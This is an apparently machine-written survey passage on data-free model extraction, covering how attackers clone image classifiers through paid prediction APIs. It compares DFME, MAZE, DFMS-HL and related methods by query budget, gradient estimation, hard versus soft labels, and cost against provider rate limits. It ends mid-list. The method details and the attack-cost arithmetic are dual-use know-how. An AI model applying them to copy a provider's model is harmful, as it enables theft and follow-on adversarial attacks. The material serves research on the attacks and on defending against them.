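# Query budgets in data-free model extraction

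## What model extraction is and why queries are scarce

Model extraction means training a copy of a machine-learning model from its answers. Typically, a company has trained a classifier, a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. The company keeps the classifier on its own servers and charges customers a small fee for each image they send to be labelled. Customers never see the classifier's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or its training images. An attacker poses as a customer, sends many inputs and trains a second classifier on the inputs and their answers. The company's classifier is called the *victim model*, and the attacker's is called the *clone* (or the student, substitute or surrogate in some papers). A *query* is one input sent and answered, and the *query budget* is the total number of queries the attacker may send.

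The query budget hardly matters for simple models. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) attacked logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of *d* input features and turns it into a probability. Each returned probability gives one linear equation in the *d* weights and one offset, so *d* + 1 queries are enough to solve for all of them. The attack took 650 queries and 70 seconds against a digit classifier they had set up on Amazon's machine-learning service. A deep image classifier has millions of weights in many layers and gives no such simple system of equations, so attackers instead collect a large number of its answers and train the clone until it gives similar ones.

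In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) name two motives for model extraction, theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants to use the classifier without paying for each prediction, or for gathering data and training a model from scratch. Reconnaissance prepares a further attack. An attacker with a clone on their own machine can read its weights and use them to design adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. Many of these will also fool the victim model. A clone can also help determine whether a particular record was in the victim model's training data. Tramèr and colleagues add that someone who has learned a spam filter's model can often evade the filter.

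### What an answer contains

Interfaces differ in how much of the victim model's output they return. Given a blurry photograph of a cat, one interface might return a *soft label*, which is a probability for every class, such as 0.70 for cat, 0.28 for dog and 0.02 spread over the rest. Another might return a *hard label*, which is only the predicted class, "cat". Some services return the top few classes with their scores.

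Whether the model returns hard labels or probabilities greatly affects the query budget. A hard label from a ten-class model carries at most about 3.3 bits of information. It shows which side of a *decision boundary* the input lies on, but not how close the input came to getting another label. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one class to another. When Tramèr and colleagues used only hard labels, their attacks on multiclass regressions and small neural networks needed up to 100 times more queries than their equation-solving attacks with probabilities.

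Training one model to reproduce another's answers goes by the name of *distillation*. Engineers developed it to squeeze a large network into a smaller one that could run on modest hardware, and they normally had the large network's weights and often its training data as well. The attacker has neither, but the training step is much the same. In notation close to that of Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey of attacks and defences, the attacker looks for

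$$\theta_C^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta_C} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathcal{L}\big(V(x_i),\, C(x_i;\theta_C)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the *i*-th of the $m$ inputs in the attacker's collection. $V(x_i)$ is the victim's answer to that input, soft or hard, and $C(x_i;\theta_C)$ is the clone's answer when its weights are $\theta_C$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ increases as the two answers differ more, and dividing the sum by $m$ averages the loss over the collection. "Arg min" denotes the weights that make this average smallest, and the asterisk marks them as the result.

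A common choice of loss is cross-entropy, $-\sum_k V_k(x)\log C_k(x)$, where $k$ runs over the classes and $V_k$ and $C_k$ are the probabilities that the victim and the clone give to class $k$. With a soft label, every class contributes to the sum, so the clone also learns that the victim gave "dog" a fairly high probability for the blurry cat. With a hard label, $V_k$ is 1 for the named class and 0 for the others, so the sum reduces to a single term and the clone only learns to give "cat" a higher probability.

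The formula does not restrict where the inputs come from. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020) defines the attacker's ultimate aim as minimising the probability that clone and victim choose different classes on inputs from the victim's own domain, such as the photographs its customers send. The attacker has no sample of that domain, so minimises disagreement on other inputs and hopes that the agreement carries over. Most of the difficulty of data-free extraction comes from this substitution. The budget also does not have to equal $m$, since some attacks use most of their queries to work out which inputs to make and only a minority to get labels for the clone.

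### Extraction with and without data

In *data-based* extraction, the attacker has real inputs that resemble the victim's training data. In *data-free* extraction, the attacker has neither the training data nor anything drawn from the same distribution, and usually relies on a *generator*, a network trained to turn random numbers into synthetic images that are useful for teaching the clone. The case for studying the data-free setting is that the models most worth stealing often owe their value to private data. *DisGUIDE* (Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the data were public, attackers could train their own model.

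Nearly all the evidence comes from a handful of public image collections that stand in for private ones:

- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, in colour and only 32 pixels square, of ten kinds of animal and vehicle.
- CIFAR-100 has photographs of the same size in 100 classes, which makes it a much harder task.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) has 73,257 training and 26,032 test images of digits photographed on buildings, again 32 pixels square and in colour.
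- MNIST consists of small greyscale images of handwritten digits and is the easiest of the four.

Some newer papers test on more datasets. *CaBaGe* (2024), for instance, adds Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing), Tiny ImageNet and a subset of ImageNet (a large collection of web photographs). But CIFAR-10 remains the common benchmark. In a typical experiment, Rosenthal and colleagues copy a ResNet-34 into a ResNet-18, two sizes of a standard image network. The victim models correctly classify 95.54% of the CIFAR-10 test images and 77.52% of the CIFAR-100 ones.

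A clone's accuracy can depend heavily on which images the attacker uses as queries. Truong and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 victim with 95.5% accuracy and trained clones on its outputs for images from other datasets. CIFAR-100 images gave a clone with 93.5% accuracy, SVHN images at best 66.6%, and MNIST images at most 37.2%. CIFAR-100 worked well because both CIFAR sets were drawn from the same larger collection, Tiny Images. But for an SVHN victim, queries of pure random noise were enough to train a clone with over 84% accuracy on real house numbers. A high score on SVHN is therefore weak evidence for a clever attack, and the same is presumably true of MNIST.

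Papers use the term "data-free" in a strict and a loose sense. Rosenthal and colleagues allow no outside images. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, 2022) allows "unrelated" ones, and for a CIFAR-10 victim it uses 40 or 10 classes of CIFAR-100 that do not overlap with the victim's. Those images still come from the same source as the victim's training set, which gives the attacker a real advantage, so query budgets under the two definitions aren't directly comparable.

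Attackers in this literature usually also know the input format and the number of classes in the victim's output. *CaBaGe* drops the assumption about the number of classes in its hard-label experiments and adds classes to the clone as new labels appear. Attackers don't need to know the victim's architecture, but the clone must have enough capacity for the task.

An attacker with no data can need far more queries than one with plenty. Jagielski and colleagues gave their attacker all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images without the labels. The attacker queried the victim on just 250 of them and trained a clone with 87.98% accuracy, using a semi-supervised method that also learns from the unlabelled images. Truong and colleagues' data-free attack used 20 million queries to train a clone with roughly 88% accuracy, 0.92 times its victim's. The victims and clones differ somewhat between the two experiments,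 so the ratio of 80,000 to one is only a rough guide. Still, it suggests that copying a CIFAR-10 classifier does not in itself take millions of queries, and that the data-free attack uses most of its queries to make up for the missing images.

### Accuracy and fidelity

There are two ways to score a clone. *Accuracy* is how often it gives the true label. *Fidelity* is how often it gives the victim's label, right or wrong. Take 100 test images, of which the victim classifies 90 correctly and 10 incorrectly, and two clones:

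| | Clone A | Clone B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 90 images the victim gets right | 85 | 88 |
| Repeats the victim's mistake on the other 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Gives the true label on the other 10 | 0 | 6 |
| **Accuracy** | **85%** | **94%** |
| **Fidelity** | **95%** | **92%** |

Clone B is a better classifier than both clone A and the victim, but clone A copies the victim more closely. A thief would take B, while someone planning to fool the victim with adversarial examples would probably want A, because it is wrong on the same inputs as the victim.

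Accuracy and fidelity can differ only on images that the victim misclassifies, since the true label and the victim's label are the same everywhere else. The gap between the two scores therefore can't exceed the victim's error rate on the same test set, which is 4.46 percentage points for a CIFAR-10 victim with 95.54% accuracy. In practice the gap is often smaller. Jagielski and colleagues' CIFAR-10 clone, trained on 4,000 labelled images without semi-supervised learning, scored 86.51% on accuracy and 87.37% on fidelity. Papers that report only accuracy therefore omit little about fidelity on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, but they may omit much more on CIFAR-100, where the victim misclassifies more than a fifth of the images.

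Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. Jagielski and colleagues trained networks several times on identical Fashion-MNIST data with the same victim's labels, changing only the random elements of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the images. Fidelity was 93.4% on test images, 67.1% on adversarial examples and 60.2% on random noise. An attacker with the victim's whole training set would face the same limit. Agreement on *every* possible input, which Jagielski and colleagues call functional equivalence, is even harder to achieve. They prove that some networks with a single hidden layer of 3*k* units need on the order of $p^k$ queries to extract, where *p* is the number of values a pixel can take. For ordinary 8-bit images *p* is 256, so a hidden layer of 30 units could require about $10^{24}$ queries. This is a worst case, built by confining the network's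 behaviour to a tiny part of the input space, and trained classifiers are easier to extract. But it explains why data-free attacks aim for agreement only on realistic images.

### Why the budget is limited

Papers most often cite money as the reason queries are scarce. Rosenthal and colleagues write that 20 million queries, the number used in several early data-free results, could cost up to $100,000, which would defeat the purpose of stealing the model. They take the $100,000 figure from Tramèr and colleagues, so it is based on 2016 prices. Google then charged at least $0.50 per 1,000 queries, or $10,000 for 20 million. The $100,000 figure matches only the top rate at BigML, a smaller provider that charged between $0.10 and $5 per 1,000 queries depending on the customer's subscription, or $2,000 to $100,000 for 20 million.

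Later prices are lower than that rate. *Amazon Rekognition pricing*, the price list for Amazon's cloud image-recognition service, starts at $0.001 per image for general labelling and falls in steps to $0.00025 for very large volumes. Twenty million images in one month would cost $13,200. Rekognition is a general-purpose service, and the owner of a specialised classifier, which an attacker would be more likely to want to copy, could charge much more. Even so, "$100,000" is best read as the top of a wide range. Whether extraction saves money also depends on how much the clone will be used. An attacker who needs only a million predictions would spend less by buying them directly than by buying 20 million to train a clone.

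Providers also limit how fast a customer can send queries. According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition endpoints and quotas*, the default limit is 50 requests a second per account for classifiers that customers have trained on the service, and 5 a second for some other image operations. At one image per request, 20 million queries would take 4.6 days at the faster rate and 46 days at the slower one. Google Cloud allows 1,800 requests a minute for most product-search queries, so the same total would take nearly eight days. Its limit applies to all of a project's applications and IP addresses combined, so spreading the traffic over many machines doesn't help. A large attack is still possible, and AWS will raise its quotas on request, but the attack has to run for days through an account with a name and a payment method attached. An attack with a budget of 100,000 queries would take 33 minutes at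 50 requests a second and cost $100 at the AWS labelling price.

Time matters because providers can monitor their traffic, and each additional query gives them more evidence of an attack. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists query monitoring among the protections providers can use. They can look for generated images, since many look little like the victim's training data. *MisGUIDE* (2024) proposes a defence that answers such inputs with deliberately wrong labels.

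All three limits assume that the victim model runs on someone else's server. Companies also ship models inside phones and other devices, and Truong and colleagues note that queries no longer add to the cost of an attack when the model is available offline. The device's owner can then query the model for as long as the hardware allows, without fees or monitoring.

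## How training a generator against the victim uses up queries

Truong and colleagues used 20 million queries in their attack, DFME (data-free model extraction), which many later papers use as a baseline. It trains two networks together, a clone and a generator. Querying a CIFAR-10 victim with random noise, which is easier to make than generated images, produced a clone with 10% accuracy, the same as guessing. DFME therefore trains the generator to produce images on which the clone and the victim still disagree, because the clone can learn the most from them.

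One round of the attack has two parts:

1. The attacker feeds 256 random vectors to the generator and gets 256 images. By querying the victim on these images and on slightly altered copies, the attacker estimates how to change the generator so that clone and victim disagree more, and then updates the generator once.
2. The attacker freezes the generator, makes five new batches of 256 images, queries the victim once per image, and updates the clone after each batch so that it disagrees less.

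The rounds repeat until the budget runs out. With $G$ for the generator, $z$ for a random vector, and $V$, $C$ and $\mathcal{L}$ for the victim, the clone and the loss as before, the objective is

$$\min_{C}\,\max_{G}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(V(G(z)),\,C(G(z))\big)\Big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over random vectors. The attacker trains the clone to make the average disagreement small and the generator to make it large. The design comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to imitate a fixed collection of real images until a second network can't tell its images from the real ones. DFME's generator has no real images to imitate, and which images are useful changes whenever the clone improves. The images don't have to look like anything in particular, and Truong and colleagues saw no resemblance between theirs and the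 CIFAR-10 photographs.

### Estimating the missing gradient

Updating the clone is ordinary training. The attacker knows the clone's weights, treats the victim's answer as a fixed target and computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which to move each weight. The generator is harder, because the attacker has to know how the disagreement would change if the image changed, and that depends partly on how the victim would respond. The chain rule isolates the difficulty:

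$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_G} \;=\; \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta_G}$$

Here $\theta_G$ is the generator's weights and $x$ is the image. The attacker can compute the second factor exactly because it involves only the generator, but has to estimate the first from queries because it involves the victim. Splitting the problem this way leaves far fewer values to estimate, since a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours) while a generator has millions of weights.

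DFME estimates the first factor by *forward differences*:

$$\hat{\nabla}_x \mathcal{L} \;=\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\;\frac{\mathcal{L}(x+\epsilon u_i)-\mathcal{L}(x)}{\epsilon}\;u_i$$

Each $u_i$ is a random direction of length 1 in the space of images, $d$ is the number of dimensions (3,072), and $\epsilon$ is a small step, 0.001 in DFME. The fraction measures how steeply the disagreement rises along $u_i$. Multiplying it by $u_i$ gives a vector that points toward greater disagreement, because a negative slope reverses the direction. A single random direction captures on average only $1/d$ of the gradient, so multiplying by $d$ makes the estimate right on average. The attacker needs the loss at $x$ and at $m$ altered copies, which takes $m + 1$ queries per image.

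A more thorough attacker could alter the image's 3,072 numbers one at a time. That would take at least 3,073 queries per image, or nearly 790,000 for a batch of 256, so 20 million queries would cover about 25 rounds. DFME instead uses a single random direction. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the true gradient. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.02, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the estimate always points at least slightly uphill, and over thousands of updates that is apparently enough. To check this, Truong and colleagues reversed the direction at random half of the time, and the clone's accuracy on CIFAR-10 never exceeded 20%.

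The method also needs a victim that accepts very precise inputs. A step of length 0.001 spread over 3,072 numbers changes each by around 0.00002, on a scale from −1 to 1. Neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit image are about 0.008 apart on the same scale, so an interface that accepted only 8-bit images would round away almost all of the change. An attacker could take larger steps, but would estimate the slope less accurately.

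### Why the loss compares logits

The usual loss for distillation with soft labels is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_k V_k \log (V_k/C_k)$, which is zero when clone and victim give the same probabilities. It works less well for the generator. Suppose the clone is already close to the victim, so that $V_k = C_k(1+\delta_k)$ with every $\delta_k$ small. The gradient with respect to the image is then approximately

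$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}} \;\approx\; \sum_k \delta_k\left(\frac{\partial V_k}{\partial x}-\frac{\partial C_k}{\partial x}\right)$$

Both factors shrink as the clone improves, so the generator gets the weakest signal late in the attack, when the remaining disagreements between clone and victim are hardest to find.

DFME instead uses the $\ell_1$ loss, $\sum_k |v_k - c_k|$, where $v_k$ and $c_k$ are the victim's and the clone's *logits*, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. In the gradient of this loss, the sign of $v_k - c_k$ replaces $\delta_k$, and it stays at +1 or −1 however small the gap gets. Truong and colleagues can't prove in general that the $\ell_1$ gradient stays larger, but their measurements during training are consistent with this. Changing the loss from KL to $\ell_1$ raised the clone's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 76.7% to 88.1% with the same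 20 million queries.

*MEGEX* (Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara, 2021) provides better evidence, because its attack doesn't have to estimate gradients. The victim explains each prediction by returning the exact gradient of its output with respect to the pixels, and the attack is a version of DFME modified to use these gradients. With the KL loss, clones reached 72.1% at 20 million queries with or without the exact gradients. With the $\ell_1$ loss and exact gradients, they reached 92.3%. So the poor results with KL don't seem to come from errors in estimating the gradient.

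A service normally returns probabilities and not logits, so the attacker has to work backwards. A network computes its probabilities as $V_k = e^{v_k}/\sum_j e^{v_j}$. Taking logarithms gives $\log V_k = v_k - \log\sum_j e^{v_j}$, which is the logit minus a constant that is the same for every class but differs from image to image. DFME removes the constant by subtracting the average:

$$v_k^{*} \;=\; \log V_k \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\log V_j$$

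where $K$ is the number of classes. If a three-class model returns 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02, the logarithms are −0.36, −1.27 and −3.91, with an average of −1.85, and the recovered logits are 1.49, 0.57 and −2.06. The result is exact if the true logits average zero, and in the three trained networks that Truong and colleagues checked they very nearly did. Using the logarithms without this correction lowered the clone's accuracy to 73.2%.

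### Where 20 million queries go

Each round of DFME has one generator step, which takes *m* + 1 queries per image, and five clone steps, which take one query per image. The share of queries that trains the clone is therefore

$$r = \frac{5}{5+m+1}$$

At *m* = 1, each round uses 256 × 7 = 1,792 queries, of which 1,280 label images for the clone and 512 help train the generator. A budget of 20 million queries allows about 11,160 rounds, in which the clone learns from 14.3 million labelled images. At *m* = 10, each round uses 4,096 queries, so the same budget allows fewer than 4,900 rounds.

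Truong and colleagues recorded how many queries the CIFAR-10 attack needed to reach 85% accuracy at different values of *m*. The last column below is their total multiplied by the clone's share of queries.

| Directions (*m*) | Queries per round | Share training the clone | Queries to reach 85% | Of which labels for the clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,792 | 71% | 10.04 million | 7.2 million |
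| 3 | 2,304 | 56% | 10.02 million | 5.6 million |
| 5 | 2,816 | 45% | 16.33 million | 7.4 million |
| 8 | 3,584 | 36% | 13.80 million | 4.9 million |
| 10 | 4,096 | 31% | 20.00 million | 6.3 million |

The totals don't rise smoothly with *m*, so chance differences between runs probably account for some of the variation. But the clone needed between 5 and 7.5 million labelled images in every case. More accurate gradients increased the total number of queries and did not clearly reduce the number of labels the clone needed.

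This limits how many queries an attacker can save by no longer querying the victim to train the generator. With everything else unchanged, the saving would be 29% at *m* = 1 and 69% at *m* = 10. Later papers claim much larger reductions. *IDEAL* (Zhang, Chen and Lyu, 2022) uses 250,000 queries on CIFAR-10, 80 times fewer than DFME's 20 million. Dropping the generator's queries accounts for a factor of 1.4 at DFME's own setting. The remaining factor of 57 has to come from training the clone on far fewer labelled images.

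Assuming that everything else stayed the same is a strong assumption, because the gradient also affects how useful the images are. Exact gradients saved Miura and colleagues only one query in seven per round, since they still queried the victim once for each image in the generator step. Yet their clones reached 72.1% accuracy after 1 million queries and 90.4% after 10 million, compared with 33.6% and 74.5% in their own runs of ordinary DFME. On these numbers, a good gradient reduces the queries needed roughly tenfold, at least for a mediocre clone. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of exact gradients, because these DFME runs ended at 80.6%, well below the published 88.1%. Exact gradients made no difference on SVHN.

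The published results also show diminishing returns. DFME's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85% after about 10 million queries, 88.1% after 20 million and 89.9% after 30 million, compared with 95.5% for the victim. On SVHN it reached 95.2% with 2 million queries, one percentage point below its victim. These budgets exclude the queries used to tune the attack's settings, such as the learning rates. Truong and colleagues acknowledge this and add that accuracy can be sensitive to those settings. An attacker facing an unfamiliar victim might therefore use queries on several failed attempts before one works.

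### MAZE and a failed reproduction

Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, developed nearly the same attack at about the same time. They also train a generator to maximise disagreement and estimate the victim's gradient by forward differences on the image. The main differences are the loss and how many queries go to the generator:

| | DFME | MAZE |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | $\ell_1$ on logits | KL divergence |
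| Directions (*m*) | 1 | 10 |
| Batch size | 256 | 128 |
| Queries per round | 1,792 | 2,048 |
| Share training the clone | 71% | 31% |
| CIFAR-10 budget | 20 million | 30 million |
| Victim | ResNet-34, 95.5% | ResNet-20, 92.26% |
| Clone | ResNet-18, 88.1% | 22-layer Wide ResNet, 89.85% |
| Clone's accuracy ÷ victim's | 0.92 | 0.97 |

MAZE uses more than two thirds of its queries on the generator, so only about 9.4 million of its 30 million queries provide labels for the clone. It also retrains the clone on stored answers, which uses no additional queries. With the same budget, the clone reached an accuracy of 94.32% on SVHN, 88.31% on GTSRB (photographs of traffic signs in 43 classes) and 82.9% on Fashion-MNIST.

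The two papers reached different results on how accurate the gradient estimate has to be. Kariyappa and colleagues fixed the budget and tried 1, 5, 10 and 20 directions. Fewer directions helped on SVHN and Fashion-MNIST, but on CIFAR-10, with 20 million queries, accuracy fell when they used fewer than 10. Truong and colleagues got their best CIFAR-10 results with 1 and 3. Kariyappa and colleagues also gave their attack the victim's exact gradients, as Miura and colleagues did, but the average gain was only 3.8% at reduced budgets and negligible at 30 million queries. Ten directions may give a good enough estimate when one does not, but DFME's figures for *m* = 10 don't fit that explanation well, and the attacks differ in too many other ways to settle it.

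Truong and colleagues tried to reproduce MAZE and could not. They worked from the paper's description because, they write, the MAZE team declined to share its code. Their best CIFAR-10 clone reached 45.6%, about half of its victim's accuracy, although they got 91.1% on SVHN. They used their own victim and 20 million queries instead of 30 million, so this was not an exact repeat. The KL loss can't fully explain the failure, because DFME with the KL loss still reached 76.7%. The two attacks also use different optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into weight updates) for the generator, and a detail missing from the MAZE paper could matter as much. Their attempt therefore failed to confirm MAZE's 89.85% but did not refute it. Later comparisons can obscure this. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, for example, lists the reproduction's 45.60% as MAZE's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

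Kariyappa and colleagues also tested a variant in which the attacker has 100 of the victim's training images, so it isn't data-free. They used these images to push the generator towards realistic pictures while keeping the disagreement objective. To reach 90% of the victim's accuracy, this attack needed 10 million queries on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million on GTSRB, compared with 30 million on each for the data-free version. They tried only seven budgets, so the ratios are coarse. The attack divided its queries between generator and clone as before, so the whole saving came from the generator making better images.

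### What hard labels break

Everything so far assumes that the victim returns probabilities. If it returns only the top class, a step of 0.001 will almost never change the answer. The victim's part of the forward difference is then zero, so the estimate contains only the slope of the clone's output, which the attacker could have computed without queries. In the rare cases where the step crosses a decision boundary, the answer changes class, and dividing that change by 0.001 produces an enormous slope. The attacker can't recover the logits either, because a hard label gives every other class a probability of zero, and zero has no logarithm.

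The clone can still learn from hard labels, so the attack weakens but doesn't fail completely. In *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, Beetham, Kardan and colleagues (2023) ran DFME with hard labels and a substitute loss that suited it better than cross-entropy. Accuracy fell from 88.10% to 68.40% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.17% to 48.91% on Fashion-MNIST, but hardly changed on MNIST, at 97.85%. Kariyappa and colleagues suggest hard labels as a natural defence against their attack, though they note that honest customers may need the probabilities and that estimating gradients from hard labels is harder but not necessarily impossible.

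*Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation from a Decision-Based Black-Box Model* (Wang, 2021) showed that an attacker can rebuild soft labels from hard ones, but only with a very large number of queries. The method, ZSDB3KD, assumes that an image close to the boundary with another class should get a fairly high probability for that class. To measure the distance from a cat image to the "dog" region, the attacker takes an image that the victim labels "dog" and runs a binary search along the straight line between the two images to find where the label switches. This gives a point on the boundary, but probably not the nearest one. The attacker then adds small random changes to that point (200 of them in Wang's experiments with real training images) and records which ones the victim labels "dog". Averaging those changes gives the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The attacker takes a step in that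 direction, searches back towards the cat image, and repeats the process until the distance stops shrinking or the queries run out.

With a distance $r_n$ for every other class $n$, Wang computes artificial logits

$$a_n = \frac{1/r_n}{S^2}, \qquad a_{\text{top}} = \frac{S}{S^2}, \qquad S=\sum_{n\neq \text{top}} \frac{1}{r_n}$$

and converts them into probabilities. Take an image labelled "cat" at distance 1 from the "dog" region and 4 from the "truck" region. Then *S* is 1.25 and the logits are 0.8 for cat, 0.64 for dog and 0.16 for truck. After Wang's scaling, which divides them by 0.3, the probabilities are about 0.59, 0.34 and 0.07.

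The attacker has no real images to start from, so it must also generate images. Wang starts from random noise and repeatedly moves each image away from the nearest boundary, assuming that training images lie further from boundaries than noise does. Every move requires another boundary search. Wang used 40 moves for MNIST and 100 for CIFAR-10, limited the search to 5,000 queries, and made 8,000 images per class.

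Estimates of the total number of queries vary widely. Zhang and colleagues estimate that rebuilding the soft label of one MNIST image takes about 1,000 queries, which would come to 80 million for all 80,000 images. Wang's own setting for this step is 5,000 queries per image, or 400 million in total, not counting the queries used to make the images. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* gives 4 billion for the whole attack, or 50,000 per image. Even at $0.00025 per query, the lowest price on Amazon's list for image labelling, 4 billion queries would cost $1 million.

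Wang argues that much of the boundary search is unnecessary. In experiments with real training images, the simple line search took around 100 queries and gave a CIFAR-10 clone with 77.92% accuracy, compared with 78.30% for the full procedure. But getting labels with fewer queries would not eliminate the queries needed to make the images, and the images seem to be the weaker part of the method. Without real data, Wang's clones reached 96.54% on MNIST, where the victim had 99.33%, but only 59.46% on CIFAR-10, where the victim had 79.30%. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* reports 67.03% with 8 million queries for a victim of similar accuracy and the same architecture. Its method starts from computer-drawn shapes and trains the generator on the clone's outputs instead of the victim's.

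## Separating generation from distillation: one query per sample

An attacker who trains the generator on the clone's outputs doesn't have to estimate any gradients. The clone runs on the attacker's own machine, so the attacker can compute exactly how its answer changes when an image changes. If the generator's loss $\mathcal{L}_G$ depends only on the clone's answers, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_G}{\partial \theta_G} \;=\; \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_G}{\partial C(x)}\cdot\frac{\partial C(x)}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta_G}, \qquad x = G(z)$$

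and none of the three factors takes a query. The victim only labels finished images for the clone, at one query per image. This is *decoupled generation*. It works with hard labels as well as soft ones, because the generator's gradient no longer depends on what the victim returns.

The generator is decoupled from the victim but still depends on the clone. The gradient is exact for the clone, but the clone only approximates the victim. At the start of an attack, the clone has random weights and doesn't resemble the victim at all. The attacker also has to give up DFME's objective, the disagreement between clone and victim, because measuring it takes queries. Attacks of this kind have instead used objectives that can be measured without the victim, rewarding images that resemble a reference collection, images that the clone classifies confidently, and batches that the clone spreads evenly over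 the classes.

### Learning from unrelated photographs or drawn shapes

*Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* combines resemblance with even coverage in an attack called DFMS-HL. The attack has four stages:

1. The attacker trains a GAN on reference images, which takes no queries. These can be photographs of things outside the victim's classes, or 50,000 computer-drawn images of overlapping triangles, rectangles, ellipses and circles.
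2. The attacker queries the victim on 50,000 images, some from the reference collection and some from the GAN, and trains a first clone on the answers.
3. Using this clone, the attacker adjusts the generator so that its images cover the classes more evenly. Another 50,000 queries then provide labels for a new clone, trained from scratch.
4. The attacker alternates single updates of the generator and the clone until a further 8 million queries run out.

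The generator's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_G \;=\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} \;+\; \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k\log\alpha_k$$

The first term is small when the generated images fool a discriminator, a network the attacker trains to distinguish generated images from reference images. This term involves neither the clone nor the victim. In the second term, $\alpha_k$ is the probability the clone assigns to class $k$, averaged over the batch. With ten classes, the sum is 0 if the clone puts the whole batch in one class and −2.30 if it spreads the batch evenly. The weight $\lambda$ is 500 for CIFAR-10.

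Covering the classes evenly matters more with hard labels, because the clone learns very little from them about a class the generator never produces. Before this adjustment, the GAN's images rarely fell into three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

The victim was a ResNet-34 with 95.59% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the clone reached 84.51% with drawn shapes as the reference images. Photographs from 40 unrelated CIFAR-100 classes raised the clone's accuracy to 92.06%, while photographs from only 10 of those classes gave 85.53%. House numbers from SVHN gave 84.83%, so real photographs were hardly better than shapes unless they came from a source similar to the victim's training data.

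DFME needed between 5 and 7.5 million labelled images to reach 85%. DFMS-HL used about 8 million to reach almost the same accuracy, but it had only hard labels. It eliminated the generator's queries, but there is no sign that the clone learned much more from each labelled image. In a test with smaller networks, accuracy had levelled off by 8 million queries, so an attacker could probably have stopped somewhat earlier.

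With 20 million queries and drawn shapes, DFMS-SL, the soft-label version, reached 91.24% accuracy, compared with 88.10% for DFME with the same number of queries. An exact gradient from an imperfect clone therefore seems at least as useful as a rough estimate of the victim's gradient, though DFMS-SL also had the shapes to learn from and used all of its queries to label images.

The clone's accuracy depends heavily on which shapes the attacker draws. With a ResNet-18 victim, it was 80.34% for large overlapping shapes, 56.30% for small ones and 85.92% for a mixture. An attacker would have no obvious way of knowing in advance which to draw. The discriminator also has to keep learning during the attack. When Sanyal and colleagues froze it in a test with an AlexNet victim, the clone's accuracy fell from 67.03% to 57.06% and the generated images degenerated. On CIFAR-100, with 10 million queries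 and a victim with 78.52% accuracy, drawn shapes gave a clone with only 43.56% accuracy, while CIFAR-10 photographs gave 72.83%.

### Confident images from a new generator each round

In 2022, Zhang, Li and colleagues dropped the reference images in *Towards Efficient Data Free Black-box Adversarial Attack*, which aimed to build a clone for designing adversarial examples. They reasoned that a victim classifies its own training images confidently, so the generator should make images that the victim would confidently assign to a randomly chosen class. Checking this with the victim would require queries and the victim's gradient, so they used the clone instead. This goal is easy to compute, but the argument for it has a gap, because a classifier can also be very confident about images that look nothing like its training data.

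They also gave the generator new random weights at the start of every epoch, which is one round of generation and labelling. In their experiments, DFME's generator settled into making images from which the clone learned nothing more. Resetting the weights prevents the generator from getting stuck in this way for longer than one epoch. As in DFMS-HL, an entropy term spreads each batch over the classes.

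The attack makes some queries beyond one per sample. One part of the clone's loss gives extra weight to images on which the clone and victim disagree, which uses labels the attacker already has. Another gives extra weight to images whose adversarial versions get the same label from both models, and checking this takes a second query. Removing this second part lowered the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.26% to 97.34%, so the extra queries made little difference on that dataset.

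The paper's query count is uncertain. It states that each epoch takes 256 queries, which would total 102,400 over its 400 epochs. But its algorithm as printed saves the images from all ten generator steps and trains the clone on every batch. That would require 2,560 labels per epoch and over a million in total, not counting any second queries. The stated budget for CIFAR-10 is 250,000 queries.

An inaccurate clone can still be good enough for making adversarial examples that work on the victim. On CIFAR-10 the clone was only 61.9% accurate, yet the victim mislabeled 98.0% of the adversarial examples made with it. Zhang, Li and colleagues give the query count as 60,000 in one place and imply 150,000 in another. Their own run of DFME used 4 million queries and reached a similar success rate, 97.8%, with a clone that was 43.9% accurate.

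### How IDEAL works

IDEAL, by Zhang and colleagues, shares its first author with that attack and keeps its confident images, balanced batches and new generators. It drops the second query and assumes that the victim returns only hard labels. One epoch on CIFAR-10 goes as follows:

1. The attacker gives the generator new random weights.
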